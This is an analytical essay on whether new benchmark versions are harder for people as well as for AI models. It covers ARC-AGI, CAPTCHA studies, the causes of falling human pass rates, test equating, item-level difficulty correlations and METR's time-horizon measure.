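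One task shows why model scores are a poor guide to how hard people would find the new version. It originally asked whether expressions such as "(not True) or False" are true. Longer expressions would be more work for people, but a reference model still got them right by writing a line of Python. The designers then replaced some terms with statements such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which blocks the shortcut but adds little work for someone who knows the capital. Other changes probably make the tasks harder for people. The average question is about six times as long as before, and one task requires reconstructing a damaged table of 30 rows and 18 columns before calculating with it.

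Some newer projects use people mainly to review questions. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) presents a system that generates harder questions from existing ones. Models that scored 80% to 100% on the originals lost between 5.8 and 72.7 points on the new ones. The paper's human "pass rates" of over 99% measure the share of questions that reviewers approved, not how many people could answer them. *ArenaBencher* (2025), which rewrites questions to be hard for several models at once, had people check 100 of its rewritten maths problems.

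Text questions that people answer better than models are also getting harder to write. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports that models nearly match the average human score on SimpleBench, and suggests that people still have more of an advantage in tasks with pictures. In one informal test, top models matched only about 40% of an IKEA product's parts to the right step in its instructions.

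### CAPTCHAs, where people fell behind

CAPTCHAs, the short tests that websites use to keep out automated programs, provide a longer record. Like ARC-AGI tasks, they are meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. In the earliest ones, users typed distorted letters, but by 2014 software could read these with over 99% accuracy. Websites turned to other tests, such as finding objects in pictures, sliding a puzzle piece into place or rotating an image.

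Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 crowd workers solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared the results with the best published attacks by other researchers:

| Type | Human time (seconds) | Human accuracy | Bot time (seconds) | Bot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | Under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA, checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
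| reCAPTCHA, pictures | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha, pictures | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest, slider | 28–30 | Unknown | 5.3 | 96% |
| Arkose, rotating or choosing objects | 18–42 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Bots were more accurate than humans wherever figures exist for both, but two of the human figures are too low or measure something else. For distorted text, "accuracy" is how often participants agreed with one another, and it rises to between 73% and 93% if capitalization is ignored. For the checkbox, the 71% and 85% match the shares of participants who got a checkbox and no picture test, so they seem to measure how often Google's software let people through rather than people's ability to tick a box.

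People generally take longer on picture, slider and object tests than on distorted text, but it is less clear whether they also fail those tests more often. Accuracy was 93% on eBay's distorted text in a 2010 study and 71% to 81% on pictures in 2023, and Searles and colleagues suggest that CAPTCHAs may have become harder. But the 2010 study's average for all distorted text was only 71%. Comparisons within one type of test are clearer. Human accuracy on hCaptcha fell from 81.4% on the easy setting to 70.6% on the difficult one, while the setting made almost no difference on reCAPTCHA's pictures.

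People took 27% longer on average to solve a CAPTCHA when it was part of creating an account than when they had signed up to solve CAPTCHAs. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), which followed over 3,600 users of a university's real account service for 13 months, also found that solving times depended on what people were trying to do on the site.

Making the puzzles harder would drive away legitimate users. In a follow-up by Searles and colleagues, 30% of participants quit before finishing, even though they were being paid. Some services now rely partly on how a visitor behaves, which is why many people see only a checkbox. Passing the picture test that may follow is weak evidence that a visitor is human. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024) found no statistically significant difference between a bot and a person in the number of challenges they needed.

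### Which human scores moved with model scores

The table groups the pairs of versions by whether human performance worsened along with machine performance. Where possible, it gives results for the same model on both versions.

| Old and new version | Human result | Machine result | Did people do worse too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG, HellaSwag | 88% → 95.6% | BERT: 86% → 47.3% | No |
| GLUE, SuperGLUE | 87.1 → 89.8 | BERT: 80.5 → 69.0 | No |
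| SQuAD 1.1, SQuAD 2.0 | F1: 91.2 → 89.5; exact match: 82.3% → 86.9% | Best model's F1: 85.8 → 66.3 | Slightly, on one measure |
| CAPTCHAs: distorted text, pictures | 9–15 → 15–32 seconds | Bot accuracy: 99.8% → 85–98% | Yes, in time; accuracy unclear |
| MMMU, MMMU-Pro | 82.6% → 80.8% (estimated) | GPT-4o: 69.1% → 51.9% | Unknown |
| BIG-Bench Hard, BIG-Bench Extra Hard | No score for the new version | Best models: over 90% → 54.2% | Unknown |

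A new version of a benchmark can be harder for AI without being harder for people. But human scores stayed high on HellaSwag and SuperGLUE because their designers removed material that people found difficult or ambiguous. Without that filtering, people would have scored 60% on HellaSwag's video captions. Human scores also held steady between the first and second versions of ARC-AGI, averaging about 60% on both, but fell to 42% on the third.

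## Why a human pass rate falls and how to find the cause

When a new version of a benchmark has a lower human pass rate, the obvious explanation is that its tasks require harder thinking. But at least six other things can lower the rate, and several can happen at once. Each should leave different traces in the data:

| Cause | What else the data should show | What the fall means for the benchmark |
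|---|---|---|
| More demanding reasoning | People think for longer before answering, and the strongest participants still do well | It tests harder thinking, as its designers probably intended |
| Longer tasks | People succeed at most of the separate steps, and failures occur throughout | It tests persistence and accuracy as well as insight |
| Ambiguous or faulty tasks | Many people give the same wrong answer, strong participants do little better than weak ones, and people reject the official answer when they see it | Its real ceiling may be below 100% |
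| Different people | The new group also does worse on the old tasks | Possibly nothing, since the tasks may be no harder |
| Weaker incentives or less time | People give up early, and scores recover with more time or better pay | Its human baseline is too low |
| Stricter scoring | The fall disappears when someone rescores the old answers under the new rule | The two versions' scores aren't comparable |
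| Selection | New testers get a different score on the same tasks, or the old tasks that designers kept already had low pass rates | The mix of tasks changed, or the testers' luck did |

### Signs in the existing data

Harder reasoning and longer tasks are difficult to separate as causes of a fall because designers often add both. Chollet and colleagues explain that in some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the solver places objects one at a time, and each object's position depends on where the last one went. Someone who gets each step right 95% of the time will complete ten such steps without a mistake about 60% of the time, even if no single step is difficult. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), which describes an AI system for solving these puzzles, lists the public tasks the system missed, many of which seem to need long chains of dependent steps. In one, the solver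 has to read a legend that encodes directions, then trace several movements while respecting borders and colours.

Wrong answers can help identify the cause. A slip late in a long task should leave most of the grid correct, while a missed rule should usually make more cells wrong. On ARC-AGI-1, LeGris and colleagues found that people's wrong answers with the correct grid dimensions differed from the correct grid in about a fifth of the cells on average. But they warn that an almost correct rule can produce a very different grid, so this measure can't cleanly separate slips from misunderstandings.

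In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the level at which people stop helps explain why they fail. All eight players who completed more than two levels of the game cd82 went on to finish it, and ARC Prize attributes the failures to a difficult start, not to the difficulty of the whole game. In lf52, four people finished all ten levels and another four completed nine. Either the last level is much harder than the rest, or the players who missed it ran out of time or patience.

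Stricter scoring is the easiest cause to test, because anyone who has the old answers can score them again. In *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of analogy puzzles, people averaged 69%, but 10.6 points of that came from answers with minor typing errors. Requiring exact answers lowers the average to about 58% for the same people and puzzles. The panel score, which is the share of tasks with at least two solvers, falls only from 96% to 93.5%.

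The scoring rule also changed between the first two versions of ARC-AGI. LeGris and colleagues scored one test grid per puzzle, while ARC-AGI-2 requires every grid to be correct, which matters for the third or so of candidate puzzles that had more than one. If people solve 62% of grids, the stricter scoring lowers the pass rate by about eight points when success on one grid is unrelated to success on the next, and not at all when anyone who solves one grid of a puzzle always solves the others. The real drop is probably nearer zero, because the grids in a puzzle share a rule.

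Who takes the test matters most when tasks need outside knowledge. One *ARCANA* puzzle depends on Kepler's second law of planetary motion, and only one of six participants knew the law and solved the puzzle. A different six might have included three solvers or none. ARC-AGI avoids tasks that need such knowledge, but groups can still differ in other ways, such as patience.

Removing tasks that people find easy can lower the average human pass rate, even if nobody writes a harder task. Entries in the 2020 ARC-AGI-1 contest together solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by brute-force search, according to Chollet and colleagues. ARC Prize removed the puzzles solved in that contest from the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation sets. If those puzzles were also easier for people, removing them would have lowered the human average, and the old puzzles that remained would have had below-average pass rates even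 before the removal.

### Ambiguous puzzles and the second guess

The LessWrong post that criticised the two-solver rule gives ambiguity as one possible reason for the low human average on ARC-AGI-2. Its argument is that even an ideal solver would average only 50% on puzzles with two equally good answers, or 33% on puzzles with three. If every puzzle had two such answers, a model that scored around 50% would already have reached the ceiling. The more likely explanation, according to the post, is that the puzzles are simply tricky, but ambiguity is worth testing for because it would change the meaning of every score.

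The post's arithmetic assumes one guess, but ARC-AGI-2 allows two. An ideal solver who sees all m good answers and submits two different ones will match the key with probability 2/m. The solver's expected score therefore doesn't fall when a task has two good answers, and it halves when a task has four.

Model scores put a limit on how common the worse cases can be. If a share s of the puzzles have m good answers and a solver gets everything else right, its expected score is:

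score = 1 − s(1 − 2/m)

The best score on the private set is 91.25%, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports. With m = 4, that gives s = 0.0875/0.5, or 17.5%, which is 21 of the 120 puzzles. The limit for other kinds of puzzle follows in the same way:

| Equally good answers | Ideal solver's success with two guesses | Largest share of such puzzles that fits a score of 91.25% |
|---|---|---|
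| 2 | 100% | No limit |
| 3 | 67% | 26% |
| 4 | 50% | 17.5% |
| None that matches the key | 0% | 8.75% |

The formula also works for puzzles with several test grids, because model scores include partial credit. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes the score as the share of grids a system gets right in each puzzle, averaged over all puzzles. The winning score equals 109.5 puzzles out of 120, which would be impossible without partial credit.

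The limit of 17.5% assumes that the winning system missed only ambiguous puzzles and couldn't predict which answers the designers preferred. If it also missed some sound puzzles, as seems likely, the true share of ambiguous ones is lower. But the true share could be higher if the system learned the designers' habits from the 1,000 public tasks available for training and so beat 50% on ambiguous puzzles. It could also be higher if the system had some luck, as the best of many contest entries probably did. Even with 30 four-answer puzzles, or 25% of the set, an ideal solver would have about a 5% chance of missing ten or fewer.

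Even at the limit, this kind of ambiguity explains only a small part of the human shortfall. If ambiguous puzzles lower people's scores by the same proportion as an ideal solver's, a human average of 60% would rise to 60/0.9125, or about 66%, without them, and people would still fail about a third of the time.

Puzzles with exactly two good answers can lower the human pass rate, because a person may see only one of them. That person has a 50% chance of matching the key and otherwise has to find the other answer. In the H-ARC data on the harder half of ARC-AGI-1, a second answer corrected about a quarter of the failures. At that rate, people who understood a two-answer puzzle but saw only one answer at first would pass it only 62.5% of the time, while a model that listed both answers would always pass.

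ARC Prize acknowledges that such puzzles exist, and the winning score doesn't limit how many there could be. So ambiguity can't have capped model scores anywhere near 50%, but it could still be lowering the human average.

### Whether the pay rewarded skipping

The same post argues that the ARC-AGI-2 testers had a reason to skip hard puzzles and look for easy ones, because they had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved.

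We can estimate the strength of that incentive from the published totals. In 515 sessions, people solved 8,277 test grids, or about 16 per session, which is one every five or six minutes. If each grid is treated as a separate puzzle, spending ten more minutes on a hard one would earn $5 if it led to a solution, compared with about $9 for spending that time on other puzzles. A participant who cared only about money should therefore have abandoned such a puzzle even if they were certain they could eventually solve it.

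There is little sign that people skipped hard puzzles on a large scale. The median attempt lasted 2.3 minutes and the median successful attempt 2.2, so the median failure must have lasted at least 2.3. If people had mostly glanced at hard puzzles and moved on, failures would have been much shorter than successes. Chollet and colleagues report that most participants worked through the puzzles in order, as instructed, and occasionally went back to one they hadn't solved. Participants who solved more puzzles per minute tended to solve a larger share of those they tried. Heavy skipping would push these two measures in opposite directions, though differences in ability could hide the effect.

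People may still have given up after three or four minutes on puzzles that needed ten. Even a small number of these cases could noticeably lower the pass rate, because any view longer than five seconds counted as an attempt. If one attempt in ten was by someone who never seriously tried, leaving those attempts out would raise the pass rate from 62% to 69%.

The crowd workers on ARC-AGI-1 had a different incentive. They earned a flat $10, with a possible $1 bonus for one randomly chosen puzzle. The interface moved them on after three wrong answers, so the quickest way past a hard puzzle was to submit anything. On the harder half of the puzzles, 9.2% of wrong answers were copies of the test input or of one of the example grids. Some of these were probably honest mistakes, but others look like attempts to finish sooner.

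Players had less incentive to persist in ARC-AGI-3. The bonus was still $5, but a typical finished game took 8.1 minutes, compared with 2.2 for a typical solved grid, so success paid roughly a quarter as much per minute. Players also earned nothing for completing eight levels out of nine. Lower effort could therefore explain some of the fall between the second and third versions. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to different pay schemes, such as a bonus per game or a bonus per level, and comparing how far they got. No such experiment on ARC-AGI tasks seems to have been published.

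### Anchor tasks and test equating

Exam boards face the same problem every year, because they need new questions but want scores to stay comparable. Kolen (1988) asks whether a student who scored higher than another, but on an easier version of the test, has achieved more. A method called equating adjusts scores for the difficulty of each version.

*Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 11* (2026) lists several ways to collect the data. The simplest are to give both versions to the same people or to assign people to versions at random. When two different groups take two different versions, testers need an anchor, a set of tasks that both groups attempt. Without one, they can't tell from the data whether a lower score means harder tasks or weaker test takers.

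Suppose that people averaged 64% on version 1 of a benchmark and 50% on version 2, with new participants and a new test procedure. The designers also gave the new participants a sample of the old tasks, and they averaged 58% on those (all figures are invented):

| | Old people and procedure | New people and procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 tasks | 64% | 58% |
| Version 2 tasks | Not tested | 50% |

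The pass rate fell from 64% to 58% on the same tasks, so 6 of the 14 points come from changes in the people and the procedure. The other 8 come from the change in tasks. To separate the effect of the people from that of the procedure, the designers would have to change one at a time.

The sample of old tasks has to be typical of version 1. If the sampled tasks had scored 70% in the original study, compared with 64% for the whole set, the change in people and procedure would have lowered the pass rate by 12 points, not 6. Only 2 points of the fall would then be due to the tasks. Comparing each sampled task with its own earlier result avoids this error.

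A reliable estimate also requires many anchor tasks. With 40 anchor tasks and ten people per task in each study, the 95% margin of error on the 6-point effect would be about 7 points either way, so the true effect could easily be zero. With 200 anchor tasks, the margin would be about 3 points.

Because one cell in the table is empty, the comparison also assumes that the new time limit affects old and new tasks equally. The limit might hardly affect short old tasks but greatly lower the pass rate on long new ones. The 8 points would then be partly due to the time limit, and only a test of version 2 under the old conditions would show this. *equate Package Vignette*, the documentation for a statistics package, describes a related assumption about people, that the anchor captures every relevant difference in ability between the groups.

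The best-known failure of this kind involved the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks what American students know. Its 1986 results suggested that reading among 9- and 17-year-olds had fallen steeply in two years, while 13-year-olds had improved slightly. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They couldn't rule out NAEP's changes to the test procedure, and they couldn't estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data.

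NAEP tested students again in 1988 to investigate the apparent fall in its 1986 reading scores. *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) describes the follow-up report, which concluded that reading had declined only slightly and that most of the apparent fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. The report's advice, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," therefore applies to the context of the questions as well as the questions themselves.

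NAEP was more careful when it revised its long-term test in 2004. It gave the old version to about 14,000 students in each subject and the modified version to more than 20,000 others. AI benchmark designers can't recruit that many people, but they could run a small version of the same study.

A question can become easier over time even if its wording and surroundings stay the same. In *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, Kolen cites a science question about acid rain that more students got right over the years, presumably because acid rain was in the news. The public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles have been online since 2019, so unpublished puzzles would make safer anchors.

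ARC-AGI-2 includes some puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 that could serve as anchors. At launch, ARC Prize used such puzzles to estimate that a low-cost setting of OpenAI's o3-preview model would score about 4% on the new benchmark. Shared puzzles could also be used to compare human results. Chollet and colleagues left the easier half of ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles out of their testing sessions but don't mention excluding the harder half, and LeGris and colleagues have results for all 400 puzzles in that harder half. Any puzzle tested in both studies could be an anchor, provided the comparison also includes puzzles that later failed the two-solver rule. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

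People can serve as the anchor between ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 where shared puzzles can't, because ARC-AGI-3 uses games. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that shared test takers can link two tests in place of shared questions, and uses language models in that role. A few dozen people could spend one session on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and another on ARC-AGI-3 games, in random order and for the same hourly pay. That would remove the difference between the groups, although a game would still be a much larger unit than a puzzle.

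### Cheaper checks

Designers who can't run an anchor study can still test particular explanations for a fall. If they suspect that people had too little time, they can give some of the people who failed more time. Existing data sometimes make this unnecessary. On ARC-AGI-1, workers had no time limit per puzzle and spent longer on the harder half than on the easier half, yet solved fewer of the harder puzzles. A shortage of time is therefore a poor explanation for the difference.

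Wrong answers can help detect ambiguity. If a puzzle is merely hard, people should fail in many different ways, but if the examples support a second rule, many people should submit the same wrong grid. Ahn and colleagues checked their 75 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for identical first answers from at least five people, and found many on some puzzles. On one that involved completing a rotating pattern, 54 people got the right answer first time, but more people gave one of the same three wrong answers.

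A popular wrong answer doesn't prove that a puzzle is ambiguous, since people may share a tempting misreading that one of the examples contradicts. Ahn and colleagues suggest that shared habits of thought may be responsible. To check for ambiguity, a reviewer can write down the rule behind the popular answer and apply it to every example. If the rule reproduces them all, the puzzle has at least two defensible answers.

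LeGris and colleagues measured something similar on the full public set of ARC-AGI-1, dividing the number of different wrong grids for each puzzle by the total number of grids submitted. On the harder half, this ratio had a very strong negative correlation with the success rate (r = −0.88), so the puzzles that people failed most often also produced the greatest variety of errors. That suggests difficulty rather than ambiguity, although the correlation is partly a result of how the ratio is defined, because a puzzle that nearly everyone solves can't produce many different wrong grids. Dividing by the number of *wrong* grids would be a better test, and anyone could run it because the released H-ARC data include every submission.

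Researchers could also look for errors that AI systems share. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI* page collects results for 80 systems on the public evaluation tasks of the first two versions, using model attempts released by ARC Prize. If several unrelated systems and several people all gave the same wrong grid, that puzzle would be worth inspecting.

The strongest participants' results provide another check. On the harder half of ARC-AGI-1, about a third of workers solved every puzzle they tried. If everyone had the same 64% chance on each of five puzzles, only about 11% would have done so. Workers who left after one or two puzzles inflate the one-third figure, but ability or effort clearly varied a lot. A puzzle that strong and weak participants fail equally often is therefore suspect.

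Five puzzles per person are too few to identify the strong participants reliably. Ahn and colleagues' data, with a median of 70 puzzles per crowd worker, are better suited to this. The data ARC Prize has released from the ARC-AGI-2 sessions, in which people attempted about 26 grids on average, would also work, but no one seems to have published such an analysis. For ARC-AGI-3, others can use the public replays to repeat the designers' search for faults on 25 games.

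The most direct check is to show people the official answer and ask whether it follows from the examples. Because people may defer to an answer labelled as correct, it would be better to show it unlabelled next to the most popular wrong answer and ask which fits. The puzzle is hard but sound if nearly everyone picks the official answer, and probably ambiguous if people are evenly split. This takes a minute or two per puzzle, far less than solving one, and the H-ARC data already contain the wrong answers needed to run the check on ARC-AGI-1.

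The best candidates for this check are the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that fewer than two people solved. Chollet and colleagues describe these puzzles as very difficult and have kept them, suggesting that they could be the basis of an even harder benchmark. But if a puzzle had a wrong answer key or four good answers, fewer than two people would have been marked as solving it too.

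## Whether people and models find the same tasks hard

A human pass rate helps predict how models will do on a task only if people and models tend to fail the same tasks. Studies usually find some overlap, but too little for human difficulty to substitute for model difficulty. An alternative measure is the time a task takes people, which predicts model results well on software tasks and less well elsewhere.

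### Three ways to compare difficulty

One method is to rank the tasks by human pass rate, rank them again by model pass rate, and compare the two orders. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Many of the values in this research are near 0.4. If difficulty roughly follows a bell curve, a ρ of 0.4 means that the harder of two tasks for people is also the harder one for models about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

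Chance variation in small human samples lowers the correlation between human and model results. In H-ARC, the ARC-AGI-1 study by LeGris and colleagues, only about ten people tried each puzzle. By a rough calculation, chance accounts for more than a third of the variance in pass rates on the harder half of the puzzles. Even if a model found exactly the same puzzles hard as people in general do, its results would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.8 with those pass rates.

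A second method counts shared errors and corrects for accuracy. Suppose a person and a model each get 80% of the questions right. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 32% of the questions, with one right and the other wrong. If they actually disagree on 24%, the ratio of observed to expected disagreement is 0.75, which means they miss the same questions more often than chance predicts. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is one minus this ratio, or 0.25 in this example.

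Item response theory goes further by putting test takers and tasks on one scale. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the chance that a test taker with ability θ solves a task of difficulty b:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A test taker whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If ability (θ) is 1 and difficulty (b) is 0, the chance of success is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%.

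The formula assumes that each task is equally difficult for people and models. Some tasks may need different difficulty values for the two groups, which testers call differential item functioning. If every task were harder for models by the same amount, the models would have lower ability. But if the gap varies from task to task, a person and a model with the same overall score will succeed at different tasks, and designers can make either one score higher by changing the mix of tasks.

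The first two versions of ARC-AGI show such a gap, if each version counts as one large task. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on the first version and 68.8% on the second, which makes the second 1.8 units harder for the model on the Rasch scale. People averaged about 60% on both, though under different conditions, so the difference in difficulty for them is close to zero.

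Tasks can also differ in how sharply they separate strong test takers from weak ones, which the Rasch model doesn't account for. This can change even when only the language of the task changes. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports an average correlation of only 0.10 between how sharply a maths problem separated models in one language and how sharply it did so in another.

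### Overlap on ARC-AGI-1

In 2024, LeGris and colleagues compared their participants with a system built on GPT-4o, which wrote thousands of candidate programs and submitted the most common outputs. Of the 400 puzzles in the harder half, with two attempts allowed, both solved 166, only the participants solved 225, only the system solved 2, and neither solved 7.

A puzzle counted as solved by people if any of the ten or so workers who tried it succeeded, and by that standard people solved 391 of the 400. That left only nine puzzles that the system could solve and people couldn't. If the system's 168 successes had fallen at random, about four would have been among those nine. The ratio of observed to expected disagreement is 0.98, almost exactly chance. The counts therefore show that a group of people solved far more puzzles than the system, but they give almost no information about whether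 both found the same puzzles hard. Comparing the system's results with each puzzle's human pass rate would have been more informative.

LeGris and colleagues compared wrong answers and concluded that people and machines make different kinds of errors. People chose the wrong grid dimensions in 26.5% of their wrong answers, compared with 8.3% for the GPT-4o system. Among wrong grids of the right size, human and machine answers each differed from the correct grid in about 19% of cells, but from each other in 25%. We can't judge whether 25% is a lot without also knowing how much two people's wrong answers typically differ.

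*Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning* (2025) found that at least one model or method solved four of the five puzzles that no H-ARC participant solved within three attempts. It describes the five as puzzles on which 948 humans failed, which is misleading because only about ten of those people tried each one.

People and models may find different tasks hard partly because they rarely receive them in the same form. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) notes that nearly all ARC evaluations give models the grids as text. A symmetry that is obvious in a picture may be hard to find in rows of numbers, while counting cells may be easier. The paper also notes that a model can reach the right grid without finding the rule a person would use, so even identical pass rates wouldn't show that people and models solve puzzles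 in the same way.

### Glimpses and searches

HumanVQA, the study of picture questions under four viewing conditions, allows a finer comparison because it has several human baselines for the same items. For each item and condition, Kang and colleagues took the majority answer of four to nine people, then calculated how often each model disagreed with that answer relative to chance.

They tested two types of model. A dual encoder converts the picture and the text into numbers separately and measures how well they match. An autoregressive model reads the picture and the question together and generates an answer. Five of the six dual encoders made errors most like those of people who glimpsed the picture for 80 milliseconds. Of the 14 autoregressive models, eight were closest to people who knew the question and could look for as long as they wanted, and three to people who looked freely without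 knowing the question. The other three, which were the least accurate, were closest to people who had only a glimpse.

Less accurate models might resemble glimpsers just because both get many items wrong. To test this, Kang and colleagues shuffled each model's correct answers among items of similar human difficulty. For most of the dual encoders, the shuffled answers reproduced the resemblance, so it needs no special explanation. Nine of the autoregressive models, including all the strongest, resembled people who searched more closely than their shuffled versions did.

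The difference between the two types is not very robust. When Kang and colleagues paired models of each type and dropped items until their accuracies matched, the autoregressive model stayed closest to guided search in only 6 of 16 pairs. No model matched people closely, either. The highest kappa between a model and a human majority was about 0.4, compared with 0.63 between one person and the majority of the others under guided search.

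Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.5%, compared with 81.0% for people in their best condition, but its remaining errors still overlapped most with theirs. Each model also correctly answered between 32 and 71 items that most people missed under guided search. For the stronger models, about three-quarters of these items came from three question sets that made up 30% of all items. One of these sets is V\*, so letting people zoom in might make the human and model difficulty rankings more similar.

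### Correlations on exams, puzzles and code

Several recent studies correlate how hard each item is for people with how hard it is for models. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used the *New York Times* word puzzle Spelling Bee, with results from 10,000 solvers per puzzle. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) used obfuscated code, which is deliberately made hard to read. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* compared the probability that models assigned to the right answer with the share of students who chose it. *RIDE* (2025) compared the accuracy of 35 models on competition mathematics with human ratings of difficulty.

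| Material | Human measure | Model measure | Correlation of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling Bee | Results of 10,000 solvers per puzzle | Share of answers missed | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Obfuscated code, reasoning models | Accuracy | Accuracy | 0.30 to 0.47 |
| Obfuscated code, other models | Accuracy | Accuracy | Near 0 |
| Intermediate English reading questions | Share of students correct | Probability given to the right answer | 0.32 to 0.56 |
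| Competition mathematics | Rated difficulty | Average accuracy | 0.52 |

The Spelling Bee result is the hardest to attribute to noise in the human figures, because each puzzle had 10,000 solvers, yet the best correlation was still only 0.42. The relationship was stronger for the reading questions than for some other school subjects, where it was weak. On some sets of questions it was reversed, with models more confident of the right answer on questions that students found harder.

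Human difficulty seems to be a better guide to which kinds of task are hard for models than to which individual items are. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) gave vision-language models six cognitive tests designed for children. The order of difficulty across tests was broadly similar for models and children, but the order of items within each test matched only weakly. Compared with the models, the human participants were better at addition and worse at fractions. Mental rotation was easier in two dimensions for the human participants and in three for the models. *HUME* (2025) similarly reports a correlation of 0.52 across 19 combinations of language task and language. With so few combinations, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.1 to 0.8.

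It is unclear whether stronger models agree more with people about which tasks are hard. In LEVANTE-bench and the Spelling Bee study, they generally did. In the code study, the most accurate model was not the one that best matched people's difficulties. That study also found that an extra load on working memory made almost no difference to the models. It suggests that models fail at carrying out the logic, while people also lose track of information. If so, a task that is hard for people mainly because there is a lot to remember could be much easier for a model.

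Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, argue that people and models differ more sharply in what they find hard. They estimated the difficulty of questions for models by fitting a Rasch model to the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks. They then compared these estimates with human-based measures of difficulty, such as school grade, expert ratings and answer length. The highest correlations were 0.56, for answer length on one set of maths problems, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps on another. Most were much lower, and the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of −0.08 on the first set.

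None of these measures is a human pass rate, so the results are weaker evidence than they appear that people and models find different tasks hard. A question for older students can be easy for them, and a long answer can be routine. Kordi and colleagues found that the human-based measures didn't consistently agree with one another either. The study is a good argument against using grade level to predict model failures, but it can't show how well human pass rates would predict them.

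Designers who can't afford human testing probably can't rely on a model to estimate human difficulty instead. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with real student difficulty, below the 0.44 of the older GPT-4.1. The models tended to underestimate difficulty, and their estimates were closer to one another than to the students' results. Kang and colleagues found something similar when they asked 12 models to predict what a person would answer after a brief glimpse or a long look. The models' accuracy changed by at most three points across conditions, compared with 14 for people.

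### Human time as a yardstick

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

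To calculate a horizon, METR runs a model on each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and β = 1, the model succeeds on 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon in this example is 30 minutes.

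This is item response theory in another form, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains. The logarithm of h is the model's ability, and the logarithm of t is the task's difficulty. METR measures difficulty on people and assumes that it applies to AI models, whereas an ordinary Rasch model would estimate it from the AI models' successes and failures.

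In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, of which 31 take people eight hours or longer. Using the larger set, METR estimated that models' time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or a little over four months. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR released a further update with longer tasks on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

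### People who don't finish

About four people tried a typical task in the 228-task set. METR ignored the failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 30 minutes and two hours would give one hour. For 29% of the tasks, it had too few successes or no valid measurements, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose one person finishes in an hour, another finishes in two hours and a third gives up after four. The recorded time is the geometric mean of the two successes, 85 minutes. If the third person would have finished just after giving up, the mean would be two hours, and higher if they needed longer. ARC-AGI-3's efficiency score has the same weakness, since its reference comes only from players who completed the level. METR's choice to leave out failures is partly justified, because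 a person who quits early may have lost interest.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies all human times by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, which doesn't change the growth rate.

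An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler suggests that more skilled people may have worked on the harder tasks, and the available data can't rule this out. If so, the times recorded for harder tasks are too short compared with those for easier tasks, and true horizons have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

### Other criticisms of time horizons

The choice of people also affects the result. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the method to a different set of machine-learning tasks, notes that METR let people use AI help on some of its tasks, which makes people faster and so shortens the models' horizons. WeirdML assumes a typical AI researcher with no AI help, but a language model estimated its human times, so neither baseline is clearly better.

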